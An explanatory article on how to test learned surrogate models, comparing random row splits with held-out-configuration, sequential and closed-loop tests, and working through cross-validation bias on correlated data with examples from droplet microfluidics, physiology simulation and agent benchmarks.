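# Testing learned surrogate models: random test splits compared with tests that imitate deployment

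## What is a learned surrogate, and how is it usually tested?

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow or expensive process, such as a simulation, an experiment or a long computation. Engineers often want the output for thousands of different inputs but can run the process on only a few hundred. They fit a model to the results of those runs, then use it to predict the remaining outputs in a fraction of the time. Surrogates are also called emulators or metamodels. The older ones were mostly polynomials and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that interpolates between known points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction), but *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) points out that in principle almost any machine-learning model can be used.

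A learned surrogate is a machine-learning model fitted to the inputs and outputs of a slower system, called the true system, and used in its place. The true system may be a simulator, which can itself be wrong about the world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a surrogate inherits the simulator's limitations and adds its own approximation error. People try to measure this added error before they rely on the surrogate. They usually set aside a random fifth or so of the recorded data, train the surrogate on the rest, and report its error on the part they set aside.

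In use, a surrogate may be given inputs quite different from that random fifth of the data. Zhang (2026) observes in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* that published accuracies in droplet microfluidics typically come from random splits of a data table, whereas the laboratory applies the surrogate to a device, fluid or surfactant that is not in the table.

### What the surrogate stands in for

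Some surrogates replace one block inside a larger simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, work with a code that simulates the collapse of a massive star. The code computes how neutrinos exchange energy and momentum with matter in every cell of its spatial grid at every time step. It does this by Newton iteration (guess, measure the mismatch, correct, repeat), which takes about a third of a millisecond per call. Their surrogate is a neural network, trained on 2.74 million logged solver calls, that takes a cell's state before the exchange and returns its state after. The rest of the program is unchanged, so the network's output goes back into the simulation and becomes part of the network's input at the next step.

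Other surrogates replace laboratory work. A droplet generator is a small channel in which one liquid pinches another into droplets, which biologists use as miniature test tubes. The diameter of the droplets depends on the shape of the channel, the two liquids and their flow rates, and no simple formula covers the whole range well. Lashkaripour, McIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Design automation of microfluidic single and double emulsion droplets with machine learning*, assembled 868 measurements from 46 devices, trained models to predict the diameter, and built a search program that uses them. A user enters the droplet they want and gets back a channel geometry and a set of flow rates, which saves several rounds of building and testing devices. Zhang studies a more automatic version, the self-driving laboratory, in which a program uses the surrogate to choose a condition, an instrument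 measures the result, and the program updates the surrogate and repeats the process.

A third use is predicting how well a machine-learning system will perform before anyone trains or runs it. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, collected about 60,000 neural-network architectures with the accuracy each reached on a standard image dataset, and fitted models that predict accuracy from a description of the architecture. The architectures come from a space of more than 10^18, too many to train them all. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, recorded 1,949 runs of 105 setups of AI agents that operate an X-ray microscope, on 53 tests. They fitted models that predict whether a setup will pass a test from settings known before the run.

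### One table, four tests

Suppose a laboratory has built four droplet devices and measured twelve droplet sizes. The numbers below are invented, but real tables have the same structure. The orifice is the narrow opening where droplets form, and the flow ratio is oil flow divided by water flow.

| Row | Device | Orifice (µm) | Flow ratio | Diameter (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 75 | 2 | 90 |
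| 2 | A | 75 | 4 | 80 |
| 3 | A | 75 | 8 | 70 |
| 4 | A | 75 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | B | 100 | 2 | 120 |
| 6 | B | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 7 | B | 100 | 8 | 90 |
| 8 | C | 150 | 2 | 160 |
| 9 | C | 150 | 4 | 140 |
| 10 | C | 150 | 8 | 120 |
| 11 | D | 175 | 4 | 180 |
| 12 | D | 175 | 8 | 160 |

A row is one recorded input and output pair. A configuration is one setting of the true system that can yield many related rows. Here it is a device, but elsewhere it may be a geometry, a simulation run or a machine. Rows 1 to 4 are related because they share device A's orifice width and any irregularities from its milling. Configurations rarely contribute equal numbers of rows. *Machine learning enables design automation of microfluidic flow-focusing droplet generation* (Lashkaripour, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), which describes the first version of the droplet tool, reports between 1 and 34 measured flow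 conditions per device.

A random row split picks the test rows at random, without regard to configuration. In this table, it might pick rows 2, 6, 9 and 12. Many papers call this an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test split, which assumes that every row is an independent draw from the same source. The rows in this table are not independent. Rows 1 and 3, which stay in the training set, come from the same device as row 2, and their flow ratios lie on either side of row 2's. Averaging their diameters gives 80 µm, the correct diameter for row 2.

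That help is legitimate if the laboratory will only ever run devices A to D, because it will have rows 1 and 3 in use too. If it plans to build device E, it will have no neighbouring rows for E, and the test has leakage, meaning that information about the test rows reaches training but would be absent in use. Thümmler and Kuroda guard against a similar problem in their solver data, where consecutive records are nearly identical. They split the data by contiguous windows instead of single records, so that a record and its near-duplicate seldom land on opposite sides of the split.

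A held-out-configuration test keeps every row of the tested configurations out of training. The laboratory would train on A, B and D and test on all three rows of C, then perhaps do the same for each of the other devices. Someone has to decide what counts as a configuration, and the most obvious column is not always the right choice. Zhang splits the 868-row droplet table by device geometry in one analysis, and by geometry together with the viscosity ratio of the fluids in another. Johnson and Abshire can hold out an agent setup or a microscopy test, and the two splits test different things. A mistake in the grouping can also go unnoticed. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) fits a surrogate to a simulator of human physiology, using 160 input points that recur in each of eight study conditions. Grouping by condition would put identical inputs on both sides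 of the split, so all rows that share an input point have to be in the same group, whatever their condition.

A sequential test goes through one configuration's rows in the order they would arrive in use. For device A, the surrogate predicts row 1 with no data from A. The laboratory then measures row 1, may use the measurement to correct the surrogate, and asks for a prediction of row 2, repeating the process for each later row. The inputs are still the recorded ones, but the order determines how much data from A is available for each prediction.

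In a closed-loop test, the surrogate's outputs affect its next inputs, either directly or through a larger program. For example, a controller without a camera might rely on the predicted diameter to keep device B's droplets at 100 µm. It adjusts the oil flow after each prediction, then queries the surrogate again. If the prediction is too large, the controller raises the oil flow and shrinks droplets that were already the right size, and the next query may concern a flow ratio that is not in the table. The star simulation has the same loop without a controller, since each step's output is the next step's input.

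A deployment-like protocol is any test that copies one or more conditions of use, so the last three tests all qualify. A few related terms will recur:

- An offline score is an error or accuracy computed on stored data, without running the surrogate in its place of use. A random row split always gives an offline score, and held-out-configuration and sequential tests usually do as well.
- The one-step error is the error of a single prediction made from correct inputs. A closed-loop test adds the effect of incorrect ones.
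- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Device E, with an orifice of 300 µm, would be an example.

### How to put a number on the error

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) remark in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* that researchers have never agreed on a single standard measure for numerical predictions, so surrogate experiments use several. As an example, the random test set above contains rows 2, 6, 9 and 12, with true diameters of 80, 100, 140 and 160 µm, and the surrogate predicts 84, 95, 154 and 152 µm. In the notation used here, $y_i$ is the true value in row $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $n$ is the number of test rows.

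The mean squared error (MSE) is $\frac{1}{n}\sum(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2$. The four errors are 4, −5, 14 and −8, and their squares add up to 301, so the MSE is 75.25. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is about 8.7 µm, in the original units. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, and the 14 µm error on row 9 makes up almost two thirds of the total.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is $\frac{100}{n}\sum|\hat{y}_i-y_i|/y_i$, for outputs that are always positive. The four percentage errors are 5, 5, 10 and 5, so the MAPE is 6.25%. A 5% miss counts the same for a large output as for a small one, which matters when the outputs in a table span a wide range. In a sum of squared errors, a 5% miss adds 100 for a 200 µm droplet but only 1 for a 20 µm droplet.

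R², the coefficient of determination, compares the surrogate with a lazy alternative that predicts the average of the test values every time:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}{\sum(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is that average, here 120. The denominator is 4,000, and R² is about 0.92. A perfect surrogate scores 1, the lazy alternative scores 0, and a surrogate that does worse than the average scores below 0. There is a trap in comparing R² across different test sets, because the denominator depends on how widely the test values spread. An MSE of 75.25 on the three rows of device C alone would give an R² of about 0.72, although the errors are no larger, simply because those three diameters lie closer together.

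Spearman rank correlation ignores the values and compares the orderings. Rank the test rows by true output and again by predicted output, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of row $i$. With no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (same order). In the example the surrogate swaps the two largest droplets, predicting 154 for row 9 and 152 for row 12, and ρ comes to 0.8.

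That swap is harmless if the laboratory wants a rough size for every droplet, but harmful if it wants the largest one. The champion is the candidate that the surrogate ranks highest in a pool. Here it is row 9, while the largest droplet is in row 12. Zela and colleagues pay particular attention to ranking for a related reason. Most architecture-search algorithms depend more on the order of the accuracies than on their values, and would make the same choices if every accuracy were multiplied by a positive constant. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, argues more generally that a surrogate's performance in the task it serves is often more informative than its raw predictive error.

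### Five ways a random row split can differ from use

Any of these measures can be computed on any of the four tests, so choosing a measure is only part of the problem. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of four decades of work on testing language technology, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) write that the split between training and test data determines which kind of generalisation an evaluation measures, and they recommend choosing the split to suit the evaluation's purpose. For a surrogate, a random row split can differ from real use in five respects. Each changes the score for a different reason, and a test can reproduce one without the other four, so each needs examining separately.

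1. What the test holds out. A random row split holds out single rows, and use often means a whole new configuration. Holding out the configuration takes away the neighbouring rows that made interpolation easy.

2. The order of the rows. After a shuffle, the training set can contain row 4 when the surrogate predicts row 1. In use, row 4 does not exist yet. Order therefore changes how much data from the current configuration is available at each prediction, from none at the start to nearly all of it at the end.

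3. Where the inputs come from. A stored table supplies correct inputs every time. In use, some inputs may be the surrogate's own earlier outputs, with their errors included. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, meet this problem with groups of language-model agents, where every agent's move changes what the others read next. They consider replacing the language model with a fitted surrogate, and point out that replaying a fixed sequence of states cannot test the feedback that builds up in a live run.

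4. Who chooses the inputs. In a random row split, chance picks the test rows. In a design search the surrogate's own scores pick them: as Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, put it, a search uses the surrogate at a single point, the top of its own ranking. An average over random rows includes that point only by luck, and gives it no special weight.

5. How the errors are averaged. Averaging over rows gives a configuration weight in proportion to its number of rows. In the 868-row droplet table, 394 rows come from just three of the 46 devices, the ones that make double droplets (a droplet inside a droplet), partly because each double droplet fills two rows. Those three devices carry 45% of an average over rows and under 7% of an average over devices. Switching from one average to the other changes no prediction at all, yet it can move the reported error a good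 deal if the surrogate handles those three devices much better or much worse than the rest.

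## When does a random row split estimate the error in use?

Training on neighbours of the test rows gives a fair error estimate only if the surrogate will also have such neighbours in use. Statisticians have stated this as an exact condition for cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation shuffles the rows, cuts them into K equal parts (folds), trains the surrogate on all folds but one, and measures the error on the fold left out. It repeats the training and testing until each fold has been left out once, then averages the errors over all rows. With five folds, each round is an ordinary 80/20 random row split, so the condition applies to a single split too.

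The condition concerns bias. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true error on average over many possible data tables, but it can still be far off on any one table.

### The criterion

Cross-validation tests a surrogate on held-out rows after training it on the remaining rows. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020) shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the error in use if a held-out row and its training rows have the same joint distribution as a future row and its training rows.

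Let $(x_k, y_k)$ be the held-out row, $T_{-k}$ the rows that remain in training, and $(x_{te}, y_{te})$ the future row. If the inputs of held-out and future rows come from the same distribution, the condition reduces to

$$P(y_k \mid x_k, T_{-k}) = P(y_{te} \mid x_{te}, T_{-k}).$$

In other words, the training rows have to be exactly as informative about a held-out row as they will be about a future one.

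A random row split estimates the error in use when the held-out rows are related to the training rows in the same way as the rows met in use will be. Independent rows from one source meet this condition, because the training rows carry no special information about either a held-out row or a row met in use. Correlated rows can also meet it. If a laboratory will only ever run droplet devices A to D, a held-out row from A is correlated with the other rows from A in the same way as the next measurement on A will be, so the random split correctly estimates the error in use.

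Rabinowicz and Rosset complain that authors often require more than this. Some require independence and others exchangeability (the joint distribution stays the same when the rows are reordered), so people avoid ordinary cross-validation on correlated data in cases where it would have worked well. The long dispute over spatial cross-validation is partly about whether these stronger conditions are needed.

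The error of one prediction depends only on the training rows, the row to be predicted and, if training uses one, the random seed. The seed has the same distribution in testing and in use, so the expected error can differ only if the joint distribution of the training rows and the row to be predicted differs. If that joint distribution is the same for every held-out row as it is in use, each held-out row has the same expected error as a prediction in use, and so does the average over held-out rows.

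This argument holds for any loss averaged over rows, not only squared error, as Yuval and Rosset (2025) point out in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*. It doesn't depend on the surrogate either, so the same condition applies to a straight line and a neural network.

Cross-validation trains on slightly fewer rows than the final surrogate will have, which usually makes the error estimate a little too high. Rabinowicz and Rosset ignore this effect, and it rarely matters with a decent amount of data.

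### Where the bias comes from

When the condition fails, it helps to split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{y}$ into four parts:

$$E(y-\hat{y})^2 = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + (E y - E\hat{y})^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y).$$

Write this once for a held-out row and once for a future row, and subtract. If both rows come from the same overall population, $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ cancels. If the surrogate also treats both rows in the same way, its predictions have the same mean and variance in both cases, and the second and third parts cancel as well. Only the covariance remains:

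$$\text{true error} - \text{cross-validation error} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_k, y_k) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_{te}, y_{te}).$$

The covariances here are conditional on the inputs. They measure whether the prediction and the true output tend to be high or low together for reasons the inputs don't explain. Suppose device A makes droplets a little larger than its geometry implies. The training rows from A pull the predictions for A upwards, and the held-out rows from A are also higher, so the covariance is positive. Predictions for a new device E still contain the quirks of A to D, but these are unrelated to E's own quirk, so the covariance is zero. Cross-validation then comes out too low by twice the covariance for the held-out rows.

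This can happen even when the surrogate isn't designed to learn the quirks. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of generalized least squares, a form of linear regression that allows for correlated rows but fits only the coefficients of the inputs. The fitted coefficients still absorb some of the quirks in the table, which is enough to bias cross-validation.

### A worked example

The simplest model with this structure is the random-intercept model:

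$$y = x\beta + b + e.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\beta$ its coefficient. The offset $b$ is the same for all rows of one configuration and varies between configurations with mean 0 and variance 4. The noise $e$ is new in every row and has variance 1. Each configuration has 20 rows. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that $\beta$ is known, so we can subtract $x\beta$ from every output, which leaves $b + e$.

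Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 16 of a configuration's 20 rows in training and tests on the other 4. For those test rows, the steps are:

1. Average the 16 remainders. The result is $b$ plus the average of 16 noise terms, and the variance of that average is 1/16 = 0.0625.
2. Shrink the average towards zero. Its total variance is 4 + 0.0625 = 4.0625, of which 4 comes from $b$, so the best linear estimate of $b$ is the average times 4/4.0625, or about 0.985.
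3. Work out how far this estimate misses $b$. The expected squared miss is 4 × 0.0625/4.0625, or about 0.06.
4. Add the noise of the test row itself, which no surrogate can predict and which has variance 1. The expected squared error is about 1.06.

The random split won't leave exactly 16 rows every time, but the error is similar with 14 rows (1.07) and 18 rows (1.05). A surrogate trained on all 20 rows has an error of 1.05 on further rows from the same configuration, so cross-validation estimates that error almost exactly.

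A new configuration has no rows in training. The best guess for its offset is the mean, 0, so the error is $b + e$, with variance 4 + 1 = 5, nearly five times the random split's estimate. The root-mean-square error is 2.24 instead of 1.03. If $x\beta$ contributes a further variance of 15 across the table, R² falls from about 0.95 on the random split to 0.75 on new configurations.

Collecting more rows from the same configurations does not lower the error on a new one. With 1,000 rows each, the error estimate from the random split would be 1.00, but the error on a new configuration would still be 5. That error begins to fall only once the training data include rows from the new configuration.

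The four-part formula gives the same answers. The means agree in every case, so only three parts need adding. The last line of the table is for a surrogate that reuses an offset fitted to another configuration.

| Prediction for | Var(y) | Var(ŷ) | 2 Cov(ŷ, y) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a known configuration, with its fitted offset | 5 | 3.94 | 7.88 | 1.06 |
| a new configuration, with offset 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
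| a new configuration, with another configuration's offset | 5 | 3.94 | 0 | 8.94 |

The last line resembles what a decision tree can do, because a tree has no separate offset to set to zero. If it has learned device A's offset through the columns for A's geometry, it will apply that offset to a new device with nearly the same geometry. In this model, offsets are independent of geometry, so this is worse than ignoring them. A surrogate that blends the offsets of several old devices has an error between 5 and 8.94. In a real table, some of the offset probably does depend on geometry, and then borrowing from similar devices can help.

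### Correcting the estimate

Since the bias is a covariance, one can try to compute it and add it back. Rabinowicz and Rosset do this for linear predictors, meaning models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outputs, with weights that do not depend on those outputs. Least squares, ridge regression, smoothing splines and Gaussian processes all qualify. If $h_{kj}$ is the weight that the prediction for row $k$ gives to training row $j$, and $h_{te,j}$ is the corresponding weight for a future row, their corrected estimator is

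$$\widehat{CV}_c = CV + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} h_{kj}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_k) \;-\; 2\sum_{j} h_{te,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_{te}).$$

The double sum is the covariance that helped the surrogate during cross-validation, and the last sum is the covariance that will still help it in use. If future rows come from new and independent configurations, the last sum is zero. If they come from a known device on a new day, the device's offset recurs but the day's does not, so the last sum includes only the device's share of the covariance.

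In the worked example, each of the 16 training rows has a weight of about 0.0615 and a covariance of 4 with the test row. The double sum therefore adds 2 × 3.94 = 7.88 to 1.06, which gives 8.94 rather than 5. The formula assumes that the surrogate weights its training rows the same way in cross-validation and in use, so 8.94 is correct for a surrogate that gives a new configuration another one's offset. A surrogate that switches to an offset of 0 for new configurations breaks this assumption. Its predictions vary less, and subtracting the lost variance (3.94) gives 5.

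To use the correction, one has to know quite a lot:

- which rows share an offset, and how large the variances are (in practice people estimate the variances from the same table);
- how future rows will relate to the training rows;
- that the surrogate is linear in the sense above, which rules out random forests and neural networks;
- that future rows come from the same population as the recorded ones, without distribution shift.

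Rabinowicz and Rosset checked the correction on simulated tables with eight groups of 50 rows, each group containing five subgroups. They fitted the model by generalized least squares and took future rows from new groups. The true error was 60.0. Over 1,000 tables, the corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the true variances or estimated them, while ordinary cross-validation was biased. But with only eight groups per table, the corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so a single table could easily have given 48 or 72.

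They also tested the corrected estimate on real purchases. From a store's records of 737,577 transactions by 5,891 customers, they drew 100 customers, fitted three models of the purchase amount, and measured the true error on 900 other customers, repeating this 50 times. The best model for new customers used only the product category, and the corrected estimate picked it. Ordinary cross-validation did not, because it understated the error of the largest model more than that of the smaller ones. On Californian house prices, the bias favoured the smaller models instead. A biased split can therefore rank the candidates wrongly, and it can favour either simpler or more complex models.

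### Classification and neural networks

Many surrogates predict a pass or a fail, like the ones that Johnson and Abshire fitted to their microscopy agents, and many are neural networks. The 2020 correction covers neither. Yuval and Rosset extend it to any loss of the form

$$L(y,\hat{y}) = L_1(\hat{y}) - L_2(\hat{y})\,y + L_3(y).$$

Squared error has this form, with $L_2(\hat{y}) = 2\hat{y}$. So does every loss for binary outputs, because $y$ can only be 0 or 1. The bias is then the covariance between $L_2(\hat{y})$ and $y$ in cross-validation, minus the same covariance in use. For the misclassification rate, the bias is twice the covariance between the predicted and true labels in cross-validation, minus twice their covariance in use.

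Without fixed weights there is no closed formula for the covariance, so they estimate it by simulation. They fit a model with random offsets to the table, then keep the inputs and draw new offsets and outputs from the fitted model. They retrain the surrogate on the simulated outputs with one fold left out and record its predictions for that fold. After many rounds, they compute the covariance between these predictions and the simulated outputs for the same fold.

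For a large network this requires an enormous number of training runs, so they offer two shortcuts. One starts each run from the weights already fitted to the full table and stops early. The other retrains only the network's last layer. They expect both to understate the bias, because the predictions cannot change as much as in full retraining.

They tested the method in four settings, and all four tell against the ordinary estimate:

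- In simulated yes-or-no data (110 rows, ten entities measured over five days), ordinary cross-validation ranked three candidate models in exactly the reverse of their true order for new entities and days. The corrected estimate ranked them correctly.
- In simulated count data, the corrected estimate was unbiased with full retraining and slightly biased with the fast approximation. With full retraining it also varied about 7% less than ordinary cross-validation when all the offsets were new.
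- For a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, they trained on about 2,000 images of 100 people and tested on 900 other people. Over 200 repetitions, the correction recovered most of the gap between the cross-validation error and the true error. Each repetition took about 50 minutes.
- For a network that predicts whether a New York rental listing has hot water, they trained on 100 small city blocks and tested on 500 others. The correction worked well for the misclassification rate. It worked less well for cross-entropy (a loss that punishes confident mistakes heavily), where the true error was occasionally very large and the correction did not capture this.

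The photographs are fairly similar to a surrogate table, with people in place of configurations and about 20 rows per person, as in the worked example.

Both versions of the correction assume the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Surrogate tables usually violate this assumption because every row from a device has the same orifice width. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, allow correlation in the inputs as well as the noise, but only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They study generalized cross-validation, which multiplies the training error by a correction factor instead of refitting the model many times.

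When rows were almost uncorrelated, the ordinary shortcut for estimating error and earlier corrections to it all gave the right error for an independent test row. When correlations extended over about 100 rows, each was too low or too high. The new correction is exact in the limit of many rows and many inputs, but it requires the noise to have the same correlation structure as the inputs. If the correlations are known, one can also calculate how much a test row close in time to the training rows understates the error of a long-range forecast.

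I expect most people who build surrogates will find it easier to hold out whole configurations, which works with any model and needs no covariance estimate. The correction, however, shows how large the gap should be and why.

### Two deployments, two answers

The same table can serve two deployments, and the criterion gives a different verdict on the random row split for each.

A random row split estimates the error in use when the surrogate will predict more rows from configurations already in the table, provided that the new rows resemble the recorded ones. If a laboratory measured device A at flow ratios from 2 to 16 and now wants to run it at 32, the new input lies outside the recorded range, and a random split no longer estimates the error. Nor does it estimate the error of a forecast, because the test rows are scattered over time while the rows to be predicted all come later.

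A random split can overestimate the error for known configurations. Suppose the table has only one row for each configuration, with the variances of the worked example. Every test row then comes from a configuration that is absent from training, and cross-validation gives an error of 5. If the laboratory keeps using these configurations, the surrogate will have been trained on one row from each, and its error will be 1.8. Rabinowicz and Rosset mention this case, in which the recorded rows are independent but the future rows are correlated with them, and note that their correction also covers it.

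In the other deployment, the surrogate will predict rows from configurations that are not in the table, such as a new chip design. A random row split then underestimates the error, by an amount that depends on how much configurations differ from one another compared with the noise within each.

In *cv*, Fox and Monette (2026) describe an R package of the same name that can hold out either single rows or whole groups. Their example uses mathematics scores from 7,185 pupils in 160 schools. When they hold out single pupils, the model can use what it has learned about each pupil's school, and its mean squared error is 37.4. The error rises to 39.2 when they hold out whole schools, because the model no longer has that information.

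The arithmetic from the worked example reproduces both numbers. The fitted variance is 2.38 between schools and 36.72 between pupils within a school. The expected error for a new school is the sum, 39.1. For a known school with about 40 other pupils in training, it is 36.72 plus 0.66 for the remaining uncertainty about the school, or 37.4. (The fitted model also lets the effect of family background vary a little between schools, which hardly changes the result.) The gap is only about 5% because schools differ much less than pupils do. In the worked example, the variance was 4 between configurations and 1 within them, so the error on new configurations was almost five times as large as on known ones.

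Some laboratories will query the surrogate about both known and new configurations. If three quarters of the queries in the worked example concern known configurations and the rest concern new ones, the average squared error in use is 0.75 × 1.06 + 0.25 × 5, or about 2.0, which neither test measures by itself.

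## How much does the error change when whole configurations are held out?

Holding out whole schools raised the error on pupils' scores by about 5%, while testing on a new configuration in the worked example raised the error fivefold. Several researchers have compared the two kinds of split on real tables, using the same data and type of model for both. The difference between the splits ranged from barely measurable to most of the score.

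### Near-identical rows

The widest gap comes from port records. In *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports*, Pacheco, Martins and colleagues (2026) re-examined published models that predict how long a ship stays in port. The data has one row for each load of cargo, so 2,074 port visits fill 153,331 rows, and with a single exception, the rows of a visit share the same length of stay. After a random 80/20 split, 97% of the visits in the test set also have rows in the training set. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored an R² of 0.82 on this split but only 0.20 when Pacheco and colleagues held out whole visits. These models don't stand in for a simulator, but a random split of a surrogate's data can leak in the same way if each simulator run fills many rows.

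The near-duplicates in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* are less obvious, because they come from how the researchers chose the simulator's settings. The simulator, Pulse, takes seven settings, such as breathing rate and the oxygen fraction of the inhaled air, and returns six outputs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers picked the settings along 20 trajectories. Each trajectory starts at a random point and changes each setting once, one at a time, which gives eight points. They ran these 160 points on a male and a female body, each healthy and at three severities of lung failure. They then fitted one random forest per output to the 663 of 1,280 runs that passed every quality check.

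A random forest's error can be estimated without a separate test set. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which misses about a third of them. The out-of-bag score comes from predicting each row with only the trees that did not train on it, so it amounts to a random row split. The researchers compared it with five-fold cross-validation that held out four complete trajectories at a time. The last column below shows the growth in unexplained variance, 1 − R², calculated from their scores.

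| Output | Out-of-bag R² | R² on new trajectories | Growth in 1 − R² (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air delivered per breath | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 3 times |
| Heart rate | 0.9964 | 0.9917 | 2 times |
| Mean arterial pressure | 0.9952 | 0.9402 | 12 times |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 0.9578 | 0.8736 | 3 times |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in blood | 0.9601 | 0.8734 | 3 times |
| Oxygen pressure in blood | 0.9494 | 0.8716 | 3 times |

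A row outside the bag almost always has a close match inside it, because the next point on its trajectory differs in only one of the seven inputs. Often that input has little effect on the output, since the three most influential inputs account for 93% of the total influence in the typical case. A tree can then predict the matching row's output and be nearly right.

R² barely falls for heart rate and air per breath without the twins, because a single input nearly determines each of them and the forest can learn that relationship from other trajectories. The three blood gases depend on several inputs jointly, and their R² falls by 0.08 to 0.09. Blood pressure's R² falls by only 0.055, but because it started close to 1, the unexplained variance grows from 0.5% to 6%.

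Part of the drop probably comes from the smaller training sets, since each cross-validation forest learns from only 16 of the 20 trajectories.

### Which unit to hold out

Johnson and Abshire tried holding out agent setups and holding out tests, the two possible units in their microscopy data. They scored the pass-or-fail predictions with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run gets a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failing run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

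A random forest scored 0.78 when whole setups were held out and 0.55 when whole tests were held out. Logistic regression, a simpler linear method, stayed near chance on both splits, at 0.54 and 0.53. Both splits hold out whole configurations from the same runs, but the forest looks useful only on the first. Which split is appropriate depends on whether the laboratory will use the surrogate for new setups on familiar tests or for tests that nobody has run yet.

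The two analyses also differ in their inputs. The identity of the test was the forest's strongest predictor, but Johnson and Abshire removed it when they held out tests. They had little choice, because a label such as "test 12" doesn't help the forest predict a test that is missing from its training data.

Even the pooled AUC of 0.78 could come mainly from separating easy tests from hard ones, which doesn't help anyone choose between two setups for the same test. If half of the tests passed 90% of the time and the other half 30%, whatever the setup, a model that looked only at the test would score about 0.81. Johnson and Abshire similarly thought their model had mostly learned how difficult each test is. They suggest describing tests by properties such as the tools required and the expected number of steps, so that a new test can resemble known ones. Their data were also uneven, because not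 every setup ran on every test and software versions changed during the study. Cleaner data might have contained a stronger signal.

Holding out a configuration can also leave its parts in training. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the first steps of an AI agent's run whether the run will succeed, so that a benchmark can stop it early and save money. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the program that prompts the model and carries out its actions. The tested agent is always absent from training. But on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its model may appear in training with another scaffold, and its scaffold with another model. Shi and colleagues had 6,757 runs by 37 agents on these tasks. They therefore ran two stricter tests, one that removed every training run with the tested agent's model and one that removed every training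 run with its scaffold.

The predictor did worse on new scaffolds than on new models. It stops a run when its confidence passes a threshold, and Shi and colleagues recommend 0.90 for new models and 0.85 for new scaffolds. At those thresholds, 82.7% of the runs it predicted would succeed did so when the model was new, compared with 69.0% when the scaffold was new. Early stopping saved 25.4% of the agents' steps with new models and 17.7% with new scaffolds. The gap in savings is larger when the threshold is 0.85 for both, at 35.4% and 17.7%.

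Predictions of failure remained more accurate. At the same threshold of 0.85, 88.0% were right for new models and 91.8% for new scaffolds, although the predictor made fewer than half as many for the scaffolds. Shi and colleagues say new scaffolds are harder because the scaffold controls the order and rhythm of an agent's actions, which most of their predictor's useful inputs describe. The two tests may also remove different amounts of training data, which could account for some of the difference. Shi and colleagues report no random row split, so their results rank two kinds of novelty but don't measure how optimistic such a split would have been.

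### A random split can pick the wrong model

A team that only wants to choose the best of several models might not mind optimistic scores, as long as the split inflates every model's score equally. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does. Its models are classifiers, not surrogates that predict a number. A recurrent neural network uses the magnetic field recorded by a smartphone to predict where the phone is in an old silver mine, choosing among 95 classes, most of which combine a stretch of gallery with a walking direction.

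The measure is macro precision. For each class, it takes the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct, and then averages over the classes. Guessing gives about 0.01. Platte and colleagues trained 112 combinations of model settings under each of three splits:

- With a random split of the recordings, the median precision was 0.992.
- With a phone that contributed no training data, it was 0.797.
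- With a person who contributed no training data, also carrying a held-out phone, it was 0.532.

When each combination was compared with itself across the splits, the median loss was 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. The training schedule also differed slightly between the splits, but in a separate comparison that difference changed the result by only about 0.007.

The leak comes from cutting the recordings into overlapping windows. A window can hold 700 consecutive readings, and if the next one starts a single reading later, the two share 699 of them. A random split then puts a near-copy of almost every test window into training. When Platte and colleagues started a new window every 20 readings instead of every 2, the random-split precision fell by a median of 0.042, and with a new window every 100 readings it fell by 0.256. Wider spacing also leaves fewer windows to train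 on, so the lost near-copies explain only part of the fall. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to choosing splits, recommends grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting, and lists near-perfect matches between test rows and their nearest training rows as a warning sign.

The random split was also poor at identifying the best settings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the settings' ranking on the random split and their rankings on the stricter splits.

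| Settings included | Random split and new phone | Random split and new person |
|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 96, without those that use only the strength of the field | −0.05 | −0.11 |
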